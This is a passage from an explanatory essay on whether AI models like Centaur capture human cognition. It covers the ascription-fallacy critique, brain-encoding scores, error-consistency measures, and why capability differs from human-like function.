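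A program based on this strategy fitted the choices better than the strategies in the original study, but Centaur did better still. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted well and the program had not. In these cases, people had picked a product that had fewer positive ratings but that a more reliable expert liked. They therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. On a measure of poor fit that also penalises complexity, the score fell from 181.7 to 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's 72.5. The final model is simple enough for a person to understand. Centaur can't explain the choices itself, but theorists can use its predictions to see how much a proposed explanation has left out.

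Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for seeing that a machine's results match people's and then explaining the machine with the theory that explains people. Aeroplanes and birds both fly, but an account of flapping wings does not explain how an aeroplane flies. The mistake is easy to make with Centaur because its developers trained it specifically to match human choices, so we should expect a close match whether or not it works like a mind.

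Da Pelo and colleagues also gave other language models information about the two-step task but no special training on it. These models fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. Training on millions of human choices may therefore matter less than Centaur's results suggest, at least for this task.

This result weakens the case that Centaur in particular has captured human cognition, but it is mildly encouraging for supporters of step 4. If models with no special training behave so much like people, they learned a good deal about how people choose during ordinary training. They could have learned this by storing descriptions of typical behaviour, though, and Da Pelo and colleagues are right that a match can't settle the matter.

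Da Pelo and colleagues place systems on a continuum rather than demanding an exact copy of the brain, since every useful model leaves something out. They quote Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener's remark that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. They consider how closely a system's structure resembles the human one, how many kinds of task it covers, and how well its performance matches people's. Centaur covers many tasks and predicts choices well, but they find that its structure is far from what theories of cognition require.

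### How researchers score a model against a brain

Evidence about structure could come from comparing a model's internal activity with a brain's. Binz and colleagues did this with scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. Their method is typical of such comparisons:

1. Scan people's brains during the task and average the signal within each brain region.
2. Give the model the same task as text and record its internal activity, x, at the corresponding moments.
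3. For each person and region, find the formula w · x + c that best predicts the brain signal from the model's activity.
4. Apply the formula to a part of the scan that played no role in step 3, and calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual signals.

The score is the correlation, which would be 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for useless ones. Centaur scored higher than Llama on the two-step task, although its training data contained no brain scans. In a second comparison, which used scans of five people reading 1,000 short sentences, Centaur's advantage shrank to an average of about 0.007 and was not statistically significant in any single layer of the network. Da Pelo and colleagues report that models without training on the task can also reach high scores.

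A high score shows that a simple formula can predict the brain's activity from information in the model. The model and the brain could share this information only because they are responding to the same events. For example, if a brain region becomes more active whenever the participant finds treasure, and the model's activity changes whenever the text mentions treasure, the formula will predict that region's activity fairly well, even if the model and the brain have nothing else in common.

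The method also favours models with more internal activity. A conventional cognitive model of the two-step task scored much lower than Centaur, which Binz and colleagues attribute to the richness of Centaur's representations. A cognitive model may track only a few quantities, such as the value of each spaceship, while a large network has thousands of numbers that the formula can combine. A complicated model could therefore score higher than a simple one even if only the simple one correctly describes how people choose.

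Van Rooij and Guest use two clocks to illustrate that systems with correlated outputs can work differently inside. The positions of an analogue clock's hands correlate very well with the digits on a digital clock, but someone who took the digital clock apart would find no cogs. The previous section's comparison of computers with porcelain leads to the same conclusion.

It is also hard to know what counts as a high score. Brain scans are noisy, so even a perfect model would not reach 1. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather et al., 2025) proposes another brain as the standard. If one person's scans predict another's with a correlation of 0.5, a model should also reach 0.5. A model that scores 0.3 falls well short, even if every earlier model scored less. The paper would also require the model's behaviour to be indistinguishable from people's.

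This is a better standard than beating the previous best model, because it gives researchers a fixed target and accounts for how much people differ. But how demanding it is depends on the recordings. A brain scan averages over huge numbers of neurons, so two brains and a network might look alike in a scan even if the network works quite differently in detail. A match also wouldn't show whether the activity does the same job in the network as in the brain. To find out, experimenters would have to disturb the activity in each and see whether behaviour changes in the same way.

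### Which questions a model gets wrong

Mistakes often reveal more about how a system works than successes do. Suppose a person and a model each answer 90% of the questions on a test correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree about 82% of the time. Researchers can measure how far the actual agreement exceeds this:

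shared pattern = (actual agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two agree on 91% of the questions, the result is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A result near 0 would mean that different questions are hard for each of them, despite their equal scores. Even a high result is not conclusive, because some questions may be hard for almost any system.

Asking several versions of the same question can also reveal differences between a model and people. A model that slips at random on 3% of its attempts at easy questions will score 97% on a single try, but it will get all five versions of a question right only about 86% of the time. People slip too, so a fair comparison has to score their consistency in the same way. The kinds of mistakes the model makes would be more revealing. If most of its wrong answers concerned pictures that people find easy, random slips would not explain the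 pattern, and researchers would have found an ability in which the model differs from people.

Researchers looking for differences between models and people might choose questions that some model has already got wrong. Their test would exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, but it could still show where the two differ.

### Why capability is not the same as human-like function

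AI systems can now prove research-level theorems, which hardly any people can do. This is strong evidence of capability, but it does not show that the systems work the way people do. If one of them also failed at picture tasks that any mathematician finds easy, this combination would be evidence that it doesn't compute the same input-output function as a person.

A proof-checking program can confirm that a system has found a correct proof, but not how the system found it. The proof would pass whether the system had reasoned much as a mathematician does or had tried millions of approaches that no mathematician would consider. To show that a system does mathematics in a human-like way, researchers would need other evidence, such as whether it has difficulty with the same problems as people, makes the same mistakes, or gets stuck in the same places.

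Exceptional ability can be evidence that a system does not function like a human. People can typically repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. A system that could repeat 200 would have a far better memory, but it would be a poor model of human memory.

Capability matters to the wider argument, since many people have claimed that machines could never do certain tasks because they lack something that only brains or living bodies have. If a machine does one of those tasks, that claim is wrong, whatever method the machine used. Someone who thought that finding original proofs required a human kind of understanding now has to accept either that machines have that understanding or that the task doesn't require it.

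The Ingenia theorem concerns human-like behaviour, not capability in this sense. Van Rooij and colleagues often write of "human-like or human-level" systems as if the two went together, but their formal definition includes only behaviour that people might display. Under that definition, a machine's correct proof would be a failure if no person could have found it.
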